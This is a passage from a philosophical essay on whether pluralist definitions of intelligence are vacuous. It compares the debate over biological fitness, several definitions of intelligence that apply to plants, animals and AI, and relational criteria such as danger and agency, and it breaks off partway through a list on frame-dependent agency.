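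Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". I think this needs qualifying, since they do not prove that all policies tie on every machine. For each policy, some machine gives it a high score, but on most machines the policies get different scores and we can rank them. Realism's ranking is arbitrary because it depends on which machine we choose. But under premise 2 every surviving species passes at the same time, so the pluralism in the charge has no ranking at all.

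A realist could remove the arbitrariness by finding a natural reference machine. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but they know of no good account of what would make one natural. To limit the bias, we could require short translators between the candidate and some standard machine, but we would then have to choose the standard machine, and the requirement might not limit the bias by much. If the favored policy must stay optimal whenever its expected reward is above one thousandth of the maximum, the translator that lets the rigged machine run the standard machine's programs needs at most 10 bits. The translator in the other direction can also be fairly short if the favored policy is simple, and doing nothing is among the simplest policies.

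### How biology met the same charge

Biologists had to answer the charge that a central idea of theirs was empty long before anyone made that charge about intelligence. Herbert Spencer summed up natural selection as "the survival of the fittest", and Darwin adopted the phrase. But if we define the fittest as those that survive, the phrase means only that survivors survive. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on fitness explains, Darwin's theory accounts for the features of living things that people once credited to a designer, and whether that explanation succeeds depends on what "fitness" means.

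The philosopher Karl Popper was the best-known critic. He thought that a scientific theory must rule something out, so that observations could refute it. In his autobiography, from the mid-1970s, he complained that biologists measure fitness by success in survival, which leaves hardly any way to test the theory. He called Darwinism a "metaphysical research programme", though he also thought it extremely valuable.

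Popper took this back in a 1977 lecture at Cambridge, where he argued that the theory of natural selection could be stated in a form that was far from a tautology. In a bold version of the theory, every organ and every behavior evolved because it was useful. This version is testable, and it isn't a tautology, because the peacock's tail is an exception that makes it false.

Popper's retraction leaves open what fitness is if it isn't actual survival. In *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* (1979), Susan Mills and John Beatty define fitness as a propensity to leave offspring in a given environment. A propensity is a tendency that a thing has whether or not it shows. Sugar is soluble even if it stays in the jar, and a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads even if it lands tails five times in a row.

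In an example that goes back to the philosopher Michael Scriven, identical twins are standing together in a forest when lightning kills one of them. The other goes on to have children. If fitness is the actual number of offspring, the surviving twin was far fitter, although no difference in their bodies or surroundings could explain it. If fitness is a propensity to have offspring, the twins were equally fit and one was unlucky. "The fitter leave more offspring" is then no longer true by definition. We should expect it to hold in most large populations, but it can fail in any particular case.

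Mills and Beatty measured the propensity by the expected number of offspring, which is the sum of each possible number multiplied by its probability. This measure ignores variance, which can affect how many descendants an animal has. Suppose that animals breed once, without a mate, and then die. One type always leaves 2 offspring, and a rival type leaves 1 in bad years and 3 in good years, which are equally likely. The expected number is 2 for both types. But after one bad year and one good year, a founder of the steady type has 2 × 2 = 4 living descendants, while a founder of the variable type has 1 × 3 = 3.

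The arithmetic means are the same, but populations grow by multiplication, so the geometric mean is the better guide to long-term growth. That mean is √(2 × 2) = 2 for the steady type and √(1 × 3), or about 1.73, for the variable type. After ten good years and ten bad ones, the steady founder has more than a million descendants and the variable founder has 59,049.

This happens because a bad year hits all the animals of the variable type at once. If each animal had its own good or bad luck, the luck would average out in a large population, and both types would roughly double every year. So fitness can't be just the expected number of offspring. Mills and Beatty raised difficulties of this kind for their own proposal ten years later. Defenders of the propensity view reply that fitness is still a propensity, but one that depends on the probability of each possible number of offspring, not just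 the mean, and on how far the animals' good and bad luck coincides.

### What carries over to intelligence

Treating intelligence as a tendency to succeed also removes the circularity from premise 2, because "this species survived, so it is intelligent" becomes an inference that could be wrong, like "this coin landed heads, so it is biased". Legg and Hutter give an example similar to the twins. Someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks you "Yes or no?" about each. You get the note whenever you say yes, so by the thirteenth note you have learned to say yes every time. You don't know that he will shoot you if you say yes to the thirteenth. An unintelligent person who never noticed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter call this "dumb luck", and they think an intelligent agent is one whose actions we would expect to succeed, even if they sometimes don't.

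Legg and Hutter's V also doesn't reflect variance, because it is an expected total. An agent that always gets half the possible reward has the same value as one that gets everything or nothing with equal chance. The difference matters greatly to an animal that can't recover from a single failure to find its way home. A measure of intelligence has to either build this difference into the rewards or depend on more than the mean.

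But biologists have two advantages over pluralists about intelligence. They have a common measure of success, the number of offspring, and they usually compare organisms that live in the same environment. A dark moth and a pale moth on the same sooty tree face the same birds, so it makes sense to say that the dark one is fitter. Biologists don't need to say whether a moth is fitter than an elephant. A pluralist can likewise compare only ants on the same salt pan, but this gives up the idea that each agent has its own problem, which is what allowed every agent to pass the test.

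Fitness also includes success that has nothing to do with cognition. The dark moth, for example, is fitter because of its color. A propensity to succeed could count as intelligence only if we restrict it to the part of success that depends on how the creature processes information. The word "cognitive" in Premise 2 already makes this restriction. Premise 3 then needs evidence that every surviving species meets it, and survival is poor evidence of that.

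### Whether survival shows that cognition works

An adult mussel has a few clusters of nerve cells and no central brain. It spends its life fixed in one place inside a hard shell, and a female can release millions of eggs in a season. If the population is stable, on average only about two of a pair's offspring survive to replace them. Almost all the rest can die without putting the species at risk. The species' survival may depend heavily on hard shells and large numbers of eggs, and very little on any decisions mussels make.

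A defender of premise 3 could reply, probably rightly, that a mussel processes information when it closes its shell in response to a disturbance, and that this helps it survive. If we count every response of this kind as cognitive, premise 3 may well be true. But we know about the mussel's response from watching mussels, not from the fact that they have survived. To find out how much a cognitive process contributes, researchers have to interfere with it and see what happens. In a 2006 experiment, Matthias Wittlinger and colleagues attached stilts to the legs of *Cataglyphis* ants at a feeding site. The ants took longer steps on the way home and ran well past the nest before they began to search for it. This result is much better evidence than the species' survival that the ant's step counter helps it get home.

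Extinction is also weak evidence that a species had bad cognitive strategies. Most dinosaurs died out after an asteroid hit the earth, but that doesn't show their strategies were bad, just as the lightning doesn't show that the dead twin was unfit.

Survival also reflects how well an animal's responses worked in the past, and its surroundings may have changed since. Mayflies find water by the polarized light that reflects from its surface. Dry asphalt polarizes light in a similar way, so mayflies sometimes lay their eggs on roads, where the eggs die. Newly hatched sea turtles head for the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is normally over the sea. On a developed coast it may be over a hotel, so the hatchlings crawl inland. These animals still exist, but the responses that served their ancestors well now lead some of them to the wrong place.

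In such cases, "its own environment" is ambiguous. It could mean the environment in which the mayfly's response evolved or the one the mayfly lives in now. On the first reading, the mayfly on the road still has a working cognitive adaptation but is using it in the wrong place. On the second, the response works at the pond and fails on the road. I think pluralists should prefer the second reading because it lets them say that a creature has got something wrong. They can then distinguish individual responses that work from those that fail, even if every species has some response that works.

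It also fits better with what they say about AI, because AI systems have no ancestral environment and no record of survival comparable to an animal's. Training is a little like natural selection in that developers repeatedly adjust a system to improve its score, and what scores badly tends to disappear. But the developers choose the score, the system doesn't have to feed itself or reproduce, and the process may take months instead of millions of years. After that, a system stays in use for as long as somebody finds it worth running. Like the large number of dairy cows in the world, its survival is better evidence of demand than of intelligence.

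If an AI system's own environment is the task its developers trained it on, then they trained it to score high there, which brings us close to the proof at the start of this section. Legg and Hutter observe that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Nobody could have learned of Deep Blue's limitation from its record at ordinary chess.

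## Pluralist definitions that leave some adaptations out

Deep Blue counts as intelligent under premise 2 if its own environment is the chessboard, but not under a definition that also requires a system to cope with rule changes. Pluralists can adopt such a definition because premise 1 doesn't entail premise 2. Several philosophers and psychologists who believe that intelligence takes many forms have proposed definitions stricter than premise 2 that exclude some working adaptations.

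### Five requirements and four marks

Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, admits that he feels tempted to drop the concept, since researchers have studied intelligence for about a century and still disagree about what they are studying. He thinks it is worth keeping if it meets five requirements:

- It should not favor any species in advance, as definitions based on language or chess favor humans.
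- It should not favor living things over artificial ones, or the reverse.
- It should leave open which mechanisms produce intelligence.
- It should do explanatory work that related concepts, especially cognition and rationality, don't already do.
- It should refine the way scientists use the word without departing too far from it.

The demand that a concept of intelligence explain something other concepts don't resembles Carnap's test of fruitfulness, and the demand that it stay close to existing usage resembles his test of similarity. Chen applies both tests to intelligence.

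Coelho Mollo finds more agreement among existing definitions than people usually notice. Many of them mention at least one of four features, and he restates these as features of behavior. A system is intelligent if its behavior is, often enough:

- general, meaning appropriate in a variety of circumstances;
- flexible, meaning that it changes appropriately when circumstances are new, altered or uncertain;
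- goal-directed, meaning appropriate to goals that the system plausibly has;
- adaptive, meaning that it changes appropriately in the light of the system's past dealings with the world.

"Adaptive" has a narrower meaning here than in premise 2. It means that the system learns from experience, so an inherited response that never changes doesn't count, however well it works.

The four marks are more like a doctor's list of symptoms than a strict definition, and Coelho Mollo expects borderline cases. But they clearly exclude one or two lucky successes, as well as any system that does well at only one kind of task, such as recognizing objects in different scenes.

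The marks also remove most of the force of the proof that every policy is best for some task, because an agent that is perfect only at a task we made up to fit it has shown no generality. The word "plausibly" matters a lot, though, because if we could credit a system with any goal its behavior happens to serve, we could invent a separate goal for each circumstance, and its behavior would look general and flexible too.

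Coelho Mollo accepts something very close to premise 1. He thinks we can judge whether behavior is general, flexible and adaptive only by considering the system's needs, body and surroundings. He also allows that different families of intelligent systems may need different explanations. But he rejects premise 2, so his view is a counterexample to the idea that anyone who judges creatures in context must call every working strategy intelligent.

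The philosopher Ned Block objected to definitions based on behavior. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible response to every possible input and looks up the right one. It would behave just like a person, but Block thought it obviously had no intelligence. Coelho Mollo replies that the laws of nature rule out such a machine, and that a list of symptoms can fail in a contrived case and still be useful. Real AI systems raise a milder version of the problem when their training data include test material. Researchers can partly address this by changing the questions, since flexibility concerns what a system does in altered circumstances.

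### Cognition already has a name

Generality and flexibility come in degrees, which leaves two options. A threshold definition counts a system as intelligent only if it reaches some level of both. A liberal definition counts most or all living and artificial systems as intelligent, most of them only slightly. Coelho Mollo chooses the threshold definition because he requires the concept to have explanatory value of its own.

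Coelho Mollo thinks the word "cognition" must cover perceptual biases, habits, innate responses and the many other processes cognitive scientists study that are neither flexible nor learned. Most cognitive scientists take cognition to be computation over internal representations, which are states that stand for things in the world and help to guide behavior. Others take it to be the activity by which a living thing maintains and organizes itself. On either view, plants, fungi and bacteria could turn out to be cognitive. The liberal wants to ascribe a little intelligence to these same systems, but doing so adds hardly anything to calling them cognitive. If the liberal then distinguishes the simple cases from the sophisticated ones, Coelho Mollo thinks the liberal view differs from his own only in its terms.

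This explains the problem with premise 2 better than the slogan that a concept which applies to everything explains nothing. "Any cognitive adaptation that works" is close to a definition of cognition that works properly. Biologists may well need that idea, but they don't need "intelligence" as a second word for it.

The last step of the argument is less convincing, because a liberal can treat intelligence as a matter of degree without setting a threshold, just as physicists measure temperature without deciding where "hot" begins. Calling a system cognitive describes its internal processes, while its degree of generality describes how widely its behavior succeeds, and two cognitive systems can differ greatly in generality. So Coelho Mollo's argument defeats the liberal's yes-or-no label but not a graded concept. A liberal who accepts this can still say that one plant is more flexible than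 another, but "plants are intelligent" would then mean only that plants score above zero.

Coelho Mollo also separates intelligence from rationality. Economists and evolutionary biologists often call behavior rational if it comes close to the best possible result by some standard, such as reward or number of offspring. Deep Blue and AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, choose rational moves in this sense, but each does so in only one game. Coelho Mollo counts them as rational but not intelligent, so on his account success in one's own environment is not enough for intelligence.

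### Judging by somebody's standards

People in every culture researchers have investigated have some notion of intelligence. In *Street Smarts*, Curry (2021) asks what they are talking about. On his account, to be intelligent is to be comparatively good at solving intellectual problems that an interpreter (whoever is making the judgment) thinks worth solving.

Curry's main example comes from Usenge, a village in Kenya where more than 95% of the children have parasitic illnesses. Robert Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko tested how well the children knew and could apply herbal remedies, and also gave them standard intelligence tests. Knowledge of remedies did not correlate with abstract reasoning, and it correlated negatively with vocabulary in English, the language of the local schools. Many families there don't greatly value formal schooling. A child who leaves school and knows her herbs may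 be intelligent by her uncle's standards and unintelligent by those of a visiting American teacher. Curry thinks both can be right, and that no further fact settles which of them is really right.

This thoroughly pluralist view can't count everyone as intelligent at once. Curry holds that smart people solve the relevant problems better than most of their peers, and at most about half of a group can do that. The label "intelligent" carries 1 bit of information if an interpreter applies it to the best half of the group, and about 0.72 bits if she applies it only to the best fifth. Curry also denies that "literally anything goes", since every standard has to concern skill at intellectual problems.

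The universality that premise 2 produces returns in a weaker form. People can value almost any mental skill, so nearly everyone might be intelligent by somebody's standards, much as Leike and Hutter found a favorable reference machine for every computable policy. But by any one interpreter's standards, some people do better than others.

Sternberg (2021), in *Adaptive Intelligence*, argues that intelligence exists in the interaction between a person, a task and a situation, rather than in the person. Suppose Ann solves 80% of a set of problems in a quiet examination room and 40% in a crowded clinic, while Ben solves 60% and 70%. Ann does better than Ben in the room but worse in the clinic, so no single number describes how either of them will perform in both.

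Sternberg thinks standard tests sample many people and a range of tasks but almost no variety of situations. As evidence, he cites the rise in average IQ of about 30 points over the twentieth century. The rise was too fast for genetic change to explain, and the gains were largest on the abstract reasoning problems that psychologists had thought least dependent on culture. He concludes that these tests measure skills that Western schooling had made increasingly important.

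People can still fail by this account. One of Sternberg's test questions describes a small child who has had a sore throat, headache and fever for three days, and asks which of five herbal medicines can treat her; some of the answers are wrong. Sternberg also imagines someone who scores at a gifted level on an IQ test and immediately does something that predictably kills him, although he wants to live. He doubts that such a person was truly intelligent.

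The wish to live matters in that example because it gives the person a standard they fail to meet. In earlier work, Sternberg defined intelligence as the ability to succeed in life by one's personal standards, within one's own culture. Curry objects that other people's standards are relevant too, since the uncle and the teacher can each judge the child by theirs. Another reason to agree with Curry is that if only a person's own standards counted, people could become more intelligent by expecting less of themselves. Sternberg's definition would then resemble the case where we made up a task to fit the agent.

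In *What is intelligent life?*, the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam make the observer even more important. They think intelligence is a human label for a jumble of traits that helped our ancestors thrive. We apply it to animals when they solve a problem in a way we didn't expect. People find it clever when California ground squirrels disguise their scent by chewing discarded rattlesnake skin and rubbing it on their fur. Nobody calls the same squirrels intelligent for freezing in front of a car, although freezing helps them avoid natural predators that are sensitive to movement.

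Desmond and Haslam accept the fact that the charge begins with, which is that all living species are equally successful at surviving. They reject the definition, though, because they deny that most species survive by intelligence. Grasses, they note, have spread around the world without planning anything. But their own account has a serious drawback, because it makes a species' intelligence depend partly on whether its behavior surprises us. Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* can plan a roundabout route to prey and follow it after the prey is out of sight. If this stopped surprising us, the spiders would become less intelligent by Desmond and Haslam's account, even though they had not changed.

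### How Gardner chose his intelligences

The psychologist Howard Gardner developed the best-known pluralist theory, which Oldenburg and colleagues also count as pluralist. Gardner defines an intelligence as a computational capacity, biological in origin, for solving problems or making products that some culture values. He recognizes eight, including musical, spatial and interpersonal intelligence.

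This definition alone would include a great many skills, so in *Frames of Mind* (1983) Gardner set out eight criteria for counting an ability as an intelligence. Brain damage should be able to destroy or spare the ability separately from others. There should be prodigies, or people who have the ability to an exceptional degree while lacking others. The ability should have identifiable core operations, a typical path of development from novice to expert, and a plausible evolutionary history. Evidence from experimental psychology and mental test statistics should support it. Finally, people should be able to express it in symbols, such as words or musical notation.

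Gardner did not require a candidate to meet all eight criteria, and he admitted that choosing among candidates was more like an artistic judgment than a scientific assessment. The philosopher John White argued that both the choice of criteria and Gardner's use of them were arbitrary, and that another researcher might have produced a different list. Sternberg and the psychologist Sandra Scarr complained that some items on the list are talents rather than forms of intelligence. We don't normally think a person who can't sing in tune is unintelligent. Gardner has replied that he doesn't mind the word "talent" as long as people also call skill with language and logic a talent.

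These complaints suggest that Gardner's definition is too broad, but it is much narrower than premise 2. For example, he has refused to add a moral or spiritual intelligence to his list. He also thinks that everyone has all eight intelligences to some degree and that psychologists should develop tests to compare people on each. As with mass, the amount of musical intelligence someone has may then explain a good deal, even though everyone has some.

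Gardner's definition is too narrow in one respect. It requires a biological origin, which excludes every AI system regardless of what the system can do. This requirement breaks Coelho Mollo's rule against favoring living things and makes the definition unsuitable for comparing people with machines.

### The case for a wide concept

The biologist Michael Levin probably makes the best case for applying the word "intelligence" very widely. His framework, *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, follows the psychologist William James in defining intelligence as the capacity to reach a goal by different means. James contrasted iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly toward a magnet, but if a card is in the way, they just press against it. Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, will find a way over it.

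By this definition, intelligence comes in degrees, and the lower degrees require only that a system keep pursuing a goal and vary how it gets there. Groups of cells can do this. In 2012, Levin's laboratory reported that many tadpoles with eyes, jaws and other facial organs in the wrong places still turned into frogs with largely normal faces, because the organs moved along unusual paths.

Levin's argument for using the word here is practical. *Collective intelligence* claims that tools from the behavioral sciences can help us understand and control systems that have no central nervous system. For example, his laboratory has briefly disturbed the electrical communication between cells in pieces of flatworm. Some pieces grew into two-headed worms, and when researchers cut these worms up again in plain water, the new pieces often grew two heads too. Levin describes this as changing the shape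 the cells aim for instead of managing each step of growth.

He also thinks a narrow concept makes us overlook some cases of intelligence. *Bioelectric networks* points out that humans are good at spotting intelligence in medium-sized objects that move at medium speeds. If we could sense our own blood chemistry as easily, we might find the work of our liver and kidneys remarkably clever. So when we fail to see intelligence in a system, our own limits as observers may be the reason.

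A skeptic can accept the experiments and still doubt that the word "intelligence" contributes anything. Engineers change a thermostat's target temperature instead of controlling the boiler by hand, and they don't need to call the thermostat intelligent to do so. The useful idea for the biologist is that the tissue has a goal and can correct its errors. Coelho Mollo's argument about cognition applies here too. But James's definition has an advantage over premise 2, because it excludes the iron filings and gives researchers something to test. They can block a system's usual route and see whether it finds another.

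In *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin of the company Evolutionairy AI apply Levin's continuum to AI agents. They propose measuring several tendencies separately, such as how well an agent's confidence matches its accuracy and how easily users can mislead it. They think "Is this system intelligent?" is too imprecise to be the main question.

### The dispute over plants

Defenders of plant intelligence argue that people underrate plants because they measure behavior by movement. *Epigenetic Memory as a Basis for Intelligent Behavior in Clonal Plants* makes this point and adds that plants react on a different time scale. The philosopher Paco Calvo has used time-lapse film to get around this problem. In 2020, he and his colleagues reported that climbing bean shoots circled differently when a pole was nearby. Castiello (2023), in *Plant Intelligence from a Comparative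 Psychology Perspective*, thinks plants are obviously intelligent.

Trewavas comes closest to accepting premise 2 in full. In *Plant intelligence dux* (2024), he calls intelligence a fundamental property of all life that raises the probability of survival and reproduction in the wild. In *Intelligence, Cognition, and Language of Green Plants*, he measures a plant's success by the number of its seeds. Plants that deal with competition and stress faster, more reliably or with fewer resources are fitter, and he concludes that they are more intelligent "on this basis".

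Measuring intelligence by fitness lets Trewavas rank plants, but intelligence measured this way can't explain fitness. He could avoid this circularity by measuring plasticity or speed of response directly and then testing whether plants that score higher leave more seeds.

Critics have attacked the idea of plant intelligence on several grounds. In 2007, thirty-six plant scientists published a letter objecting to the new field of "plant neurobiology" because plants have no neurons, synapses or brain. *Understanding interdisciplinary perspectives of plant intelligence* reports three further objections: that plants make no conscious decisions, that the label is unnecessary, and that it is hard to say what counts as an individual plant. More recently, Kingsland and Taiz accused defenders of the idea of misusing quotations from earlier scientists, which Trewavas denies.

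For anyone who accepts Coelho Mollo's requirements, plants' lack of neurons is a weak objection to calling them intelligent, because he leaves the mechanism open. An objection based on consciousness is also weak, because consciousness isn't among his four marks. A much better objection is that the label is unnecessary, which is the vacuity charge on a smaller scale. To answer it, defenders need to show that plants do something that "responsive" or "cognitive" doesn't already describe.

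Learning would be a good candidate, but the evidence that plants learn is shaky. In 2016, Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported that pea seedlings had learned to associate the breeze from a fan with light, and grew toward the breeze when the light was off. Kasey Markel repeated the experiment in 2020 with more plants, and with observers who didn't know which treatment each plant had received, and found no such effect. A Venus flytrap keeps a short record of events, since it usually closes only after two touches within about twenty seconds, but this is a fixed response that it didn't learn.

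*Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* offers a compromise similar to Coelho Mollo's. It uses "cognition" for the way an organism integrates information and adjusts its responses, and reserves "intelligence" for flexible problem solving when more than one response is possible. With these definitions, biologists can agree that plants process information in sophisticated ways and then investigate which plants, if any, solve problems intelligently.

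### Seven cases

The table compares premise 2 with three of these alternatives. Coelho Mollo himself rules out chess programs and leaves open whether plants are intelligent until there is more evidence. For the other entries, we apply each definition to what we know about the case. Curry wrote about people judging other people, so we extend his account by naming someone who might count each system as intelligent.

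| Case | Premise 2: a cognitive strategy that works | James and Levin: the same goal by different means | Coelho Mollo: enough of the four marks | Curry: intelligent for whom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert ant | Yes | Yes, in navigation | Borderline, because its flexibility is mostly in navigation | Someone who values finding the way home |
| Plant | Yes, if its signaling is cognitive | Yes, to a low degree | Open | Someone who values skill in finding light |
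| Slime mould | Yes, if its signaling is cognitive | Yes, to a low degree | Open | Someone who values finding short routes |
| Thermostat | Only if a steady temperature is its own success | No, or barely | No | Hardly anyone |
| Chess program | Yes, if the chessboard is its environment | Yes, within chess | No | A chess player |
| Octopus | Yes | Yes | Probably yes | Someone who values escaping from tanks |
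| Language-model agent | Yes, if its training tasks are its environment | Yes, in many domains | Probably yes, with doubts about its goals | An employer who needs software |

The slime mould is hard to classify. It is a single giant cell, and when researchers put food at two ends of a maze, it withdrew from the dead ends and left a tube along the shortest path. Slime moulds can also get used to a bitter but harmless substance and cross it more readily, which is at least a simple form of learning. Gates Cambridge's *Towards a smarter definition of intelligence* (2017) reports that Corina Logan and colleagues have proposed combining evidence of flexible behavior with evidence about neuroanatomy and about how unpredictable the environment is. That may help with birds and mammals, but a slime mould has no neuroanatomy.

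Octopuses fit most definitions fairly easily, since they learn, explore and solve unfamiliar problems. But much of an octopus's nervous system is in its arms, and Oldenburg and colleagues ask whether we should call the brain, an arm or the whole animal intelligent. All of the definitions in the table can be applied to the whole animal without settling how its brain and arms divide the work.

A current language-model agent can write software, look things up and revise its plan when a command fails, which looks general and flexible. It also uses the results of earlier steps, although developers usually leave its network unchanged between rounds of training. It is less clear whether the agent has goals of its own or only works toward its user's goals. Coelho Mollo requires only goals that a system plausibly has, so an agent that steadily pursues an assigned goal may well qualify.

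The agent and the chess program have much the same answer in the premise 2 column but opposite answers in Coelho Mollo's, so his definition is more informative for someone who wants to know how far an AI system's abilities extend.

### Which pluralists the charge reaches

The charge applies to people who accept premise 2 and use "intelligent" as a yes-or-no label for living things. Trewavas, who states that all life is intelligent, is the clearest example. The charge doesn't apply to Coelho Mollo, and it would apply to Levin only if he stopped treating intelligence as a matter of degree.

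A strict pluralist could object that Coelho Mollo's four marks are really a universal standard, because he asks the same four questions about every system. That seems fair, but Curry offers a way to exclude things without a universal standard. The uncle and the teacher use different standards that can't be combined into one, and children can fall short of either. Rejecting universal standards therefore doesn't commit pluralists to premise 2 unless they also judge each creature by its own way of succeeding.

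Curry's option still requires comparison, since the people he calls intelligent are better at something than other people are. Pluralists who call every comparison between systems meaningless can't use this option. They could say that a particular ant failed to get home, but they couldn't say that any surviving species lacked intelligence, so the charge does apply to them.

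## What a relational criterion is and when it too applies to everything

Even strict pluralists can call some species dangerous. Oldenburg and colleagues describe danger, efficiency and innovativeness as relational, so whether these concepts can do better than intelligence depends on what "relational" means.

### Poisonous to dogs

A relational criterion is a property that a system has only in relation to something else. For example, chocolate is poisonous to dogs because they break down theobromine, one of its ingredients, much more slowly than people do. It makes little sense to ask whether chocolate is poisonous without saying to whom, but the claim that it is poisonous to dogs is objective and true no matter who makes it.

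A subjective property depends on how somebody feels about or judges a thing. Chocolate is delicious to Ann only if she likes it. An observer-dependent property depends on how people interpret or use a thing. A banknote is money because people treat it as money, although no single person can make it worthless by disliking it. The philosopher John Searle thought being a digital computer is observer-dependent too. In a passage in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Searle's Argument*, he says nobody could discover this property in a machine's physics alone, because an observer has to interpret the physical features as symbols.

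We can tell these cases apart by asking what would happen if everyone changed their minds about a thing and nothing else changed. Chocolate would still poison dogs if people came to believe it was safe for them, but banknotes would stop being money if people stopped accepting them.

"Relational" is easily confused with "observer-dependent", which is a stronger claim. *Extended Creativity* (2025), a framework for creative work that people do with AI, calls creative agency "essentially relational" because it depends on whether an entity's actions are perceived as significant, but this makes it observer-dependent. Danger does not depend on perception in this way, since a system can be dangerous even when nobody notices what it is doing.

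"Relational" also doesn't mean "extrinsic". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) explains that a thing has its intrinsic properties, such as mass, purely because of the way it is, and its extrinsic properties, such as weight, because of how it interacts with the world. Having longer legs than arms is relational but seems intrinsic, since it depends on nothing outside the body. *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties*, another encyclopedia article, gives the harder case of a key's power to open a certain kind of lock. This power seems to involve locks, but a key could have it even if it were alone in the world.

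Chocolate's power to poison dogs is intrinsic, like the key's power, but its danger to a particular dog is extrinsic because it depends on whether the dog can reach it. A bar on the floor endangers the dog, while an identical bar in a locked cupboard doesn't. A thing can therefore become dangerous without changing, just as Xanthippe became a widow when Socrates died. An AI model that is harmless on an isolated computer may become dangerous when somebody connects it to a bank's payment system, and testing only the model won't reveal the difference.

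### Danger with its places filled

We can write danger as a relation with four places:

D(x, y, e, t): x is dangerous to y, in environment e, over time t.

Philosophers call the things that fill these places the relata. Changing any of them can change the answer. A great white shark is dangerous to a seal but not to a blue whale, and it is much less dangerous to a seal on a rock than to one in the water. Water from lead pipes may do no noticeable harm in a day but serious harm over ten years.

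If we leave a place open, the natural way to read it is as "something". Then x is dangerous if it is dangerous to some agent, in some environment, over some time:

∃y ∃e ∃t D(x, y, e, t)

Almost every organism meets this condition if we count any living thing as an agent. Rabbits are dangerous to clover, and clover can smother seedlings. The other two criteria have the same problem. Every policy is the best for some task, so everything is efficient at some task. A pigeon is innovative compared with a mussel. The charge of vacuity therefore also applies to the properties that were supposed to replace intelligence.

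Reading the open place as "everything" doesn't help, as a simple case with four animals shows.

| Animal | Dangerous to aphids | Dangerous to mice | Dangerous to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladybird | Yes | No | No |
| Barn owl | No | Yes | No |
| Malaria mosquito | No | No | Yes |
| Rattlesnake | No | Yes | Yes |

"Dangerous to something in the table" applies to all four animals and "dangerous to everything in the table" applies to none, so each label carries 0 bits of information about them. "Dangerous to people" applies to two of the four and carries 1 bit. "Dangerous to aphids" applies to one and carries 0.81 bits.

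Oldenburg and colleagues mention a specific set of species, so they may expect someone to fill the places. But they don't say which species belong in the set or who should choose them.

Researchers who define agency mathematically have met the same problem. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) count part of a system as an agent if it responds rationally to some utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a score. If every outcome gets the same score, every response is as good as any other, so everything counts as an agent. They point out that describing something this way yields no false predictions, but no informative ones either.

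They therefore define a "non-trivial" agent, whose behavior must differ between at least two settings of the rest of the system. This excludes anything that always behaves the same way. But if we still allow the constant utility function, anything that changes its behavior for any reason qualifies. To get informative predictions, we also have to specify the utility function.

### How the comparison class reverses a verdict

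Innovativeness shows most clearly why it matters what we put in the places of a relational criterion. Some crows in New Caledonia make hooked tools from twigs, and some cockatoos in Sydney have learned to open household bins. Suppose a method is innovative if fewer than 10% of the comparison class use it, a threshold invented for this example.

| Method | Share of the bird's own population that uses it | Share of all bird species that use it |
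|---|---|---|
| Crow: makes hooked tools | 60% | 0.1% |
| Cockatoo: feeds from human rubbish | 5% | 15% |

The cockatoo is innovative compared with its own population but not compared with all bird species, and the reverse is true of the crow. Both comparisons are correct, so "Which bird is more innovative?" has no answer until we choose a comparison class.

We also have to choose the class in advance. Suppose a company can compare its product with any of ten classes, and each has an independent 20% chance of making the product look good. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. So if the company picks the class after seeing the results, a good result is weak evidence. Medical researchers have a similar reason to register a drug trial's main outcome before the trial starts.

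### Whether danger needs a common scale

Pluralists face another difficulty even after they specify each term of the relation. People who assess risk want to know whether one system is more dangerous than another, which seems to require a common scale, but strict pluralists reject comparisons between systems as a category error. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge this problem, asking how we could tell whether a machine will become dangerous if we can't assess it on metrics that make sense to us.

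The best reply is that the scale measures effects on those affected rather than features of the systems. Mosquitoes kill several hundred thousand people a year, mostly by spreading malaria, and hippos kill perhaps 500. We can rank them by deaths without comparing how a mosquito finds blood with how a hippo defends its stretch of river. Each death counts the same whichever animal caused it, so the pluralist's objection to comparing minds doesn't apply.

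This reply works, but only when y is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to judge whether a pesticide is more dangerous to bees than a hippo is to people. We also have to specify x. Mosquitoes as a group kill far more people than hippos do, but a single hippo is much more dangerous than a single mosquito. The same ambiguity affects AI systems, since a developer can run one copy of a model or a million.

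Losses also come in several kinds. Suppose system A causes two deaths and $10 million of damage, while system B causes no deaths and $40 million of damage. If we value a life at $10 million, A's total loss is $30 million and B is worse. At $20 million a life, A's total is $50 million and A is worse. The ranking changes at $15 million, and we can't learn what a life is worth by studying either system.

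Pluralists can partly avoid this choice by giving up a complete ranking. They could instead use a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. A third system that causes three deaths and $50 million of damage would rank as worse than A and B whatever price we put on a life, but A and B would not be ranked against each other. *A Matter of Time* (2026) uses a partial order for agency, because a system can meet some of the conditions that make up agency without meeting others, and no single scale captures them.

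A harder problem is that a new system has no record of deaths or losses, so we can predict the harm it will do only if we know something about what it can do. Pluralists can find this out task by task, but not by measuring harm in lives and money. So the reply shows that pluralists can compare dangers without a common measure of minds, but not that they can predict them without one.

### Agency measured relative to a frame

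In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. They think we can decide whether a system has agency only after choosing a reference frame, which consists of four commitments. Their main example is a thermostat.

- A boundary between the system and its surroundings. We could draw it around the thermostat in several ways, for instance with or without the dial.
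- A set of causal variables, which settles whether the system is the source of its own action. Perhaps the thermostat turns on the heating, or perhaps the person who set it does.
- A principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones. We could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill.
- A choice of which changes in behavior count as adaptation.

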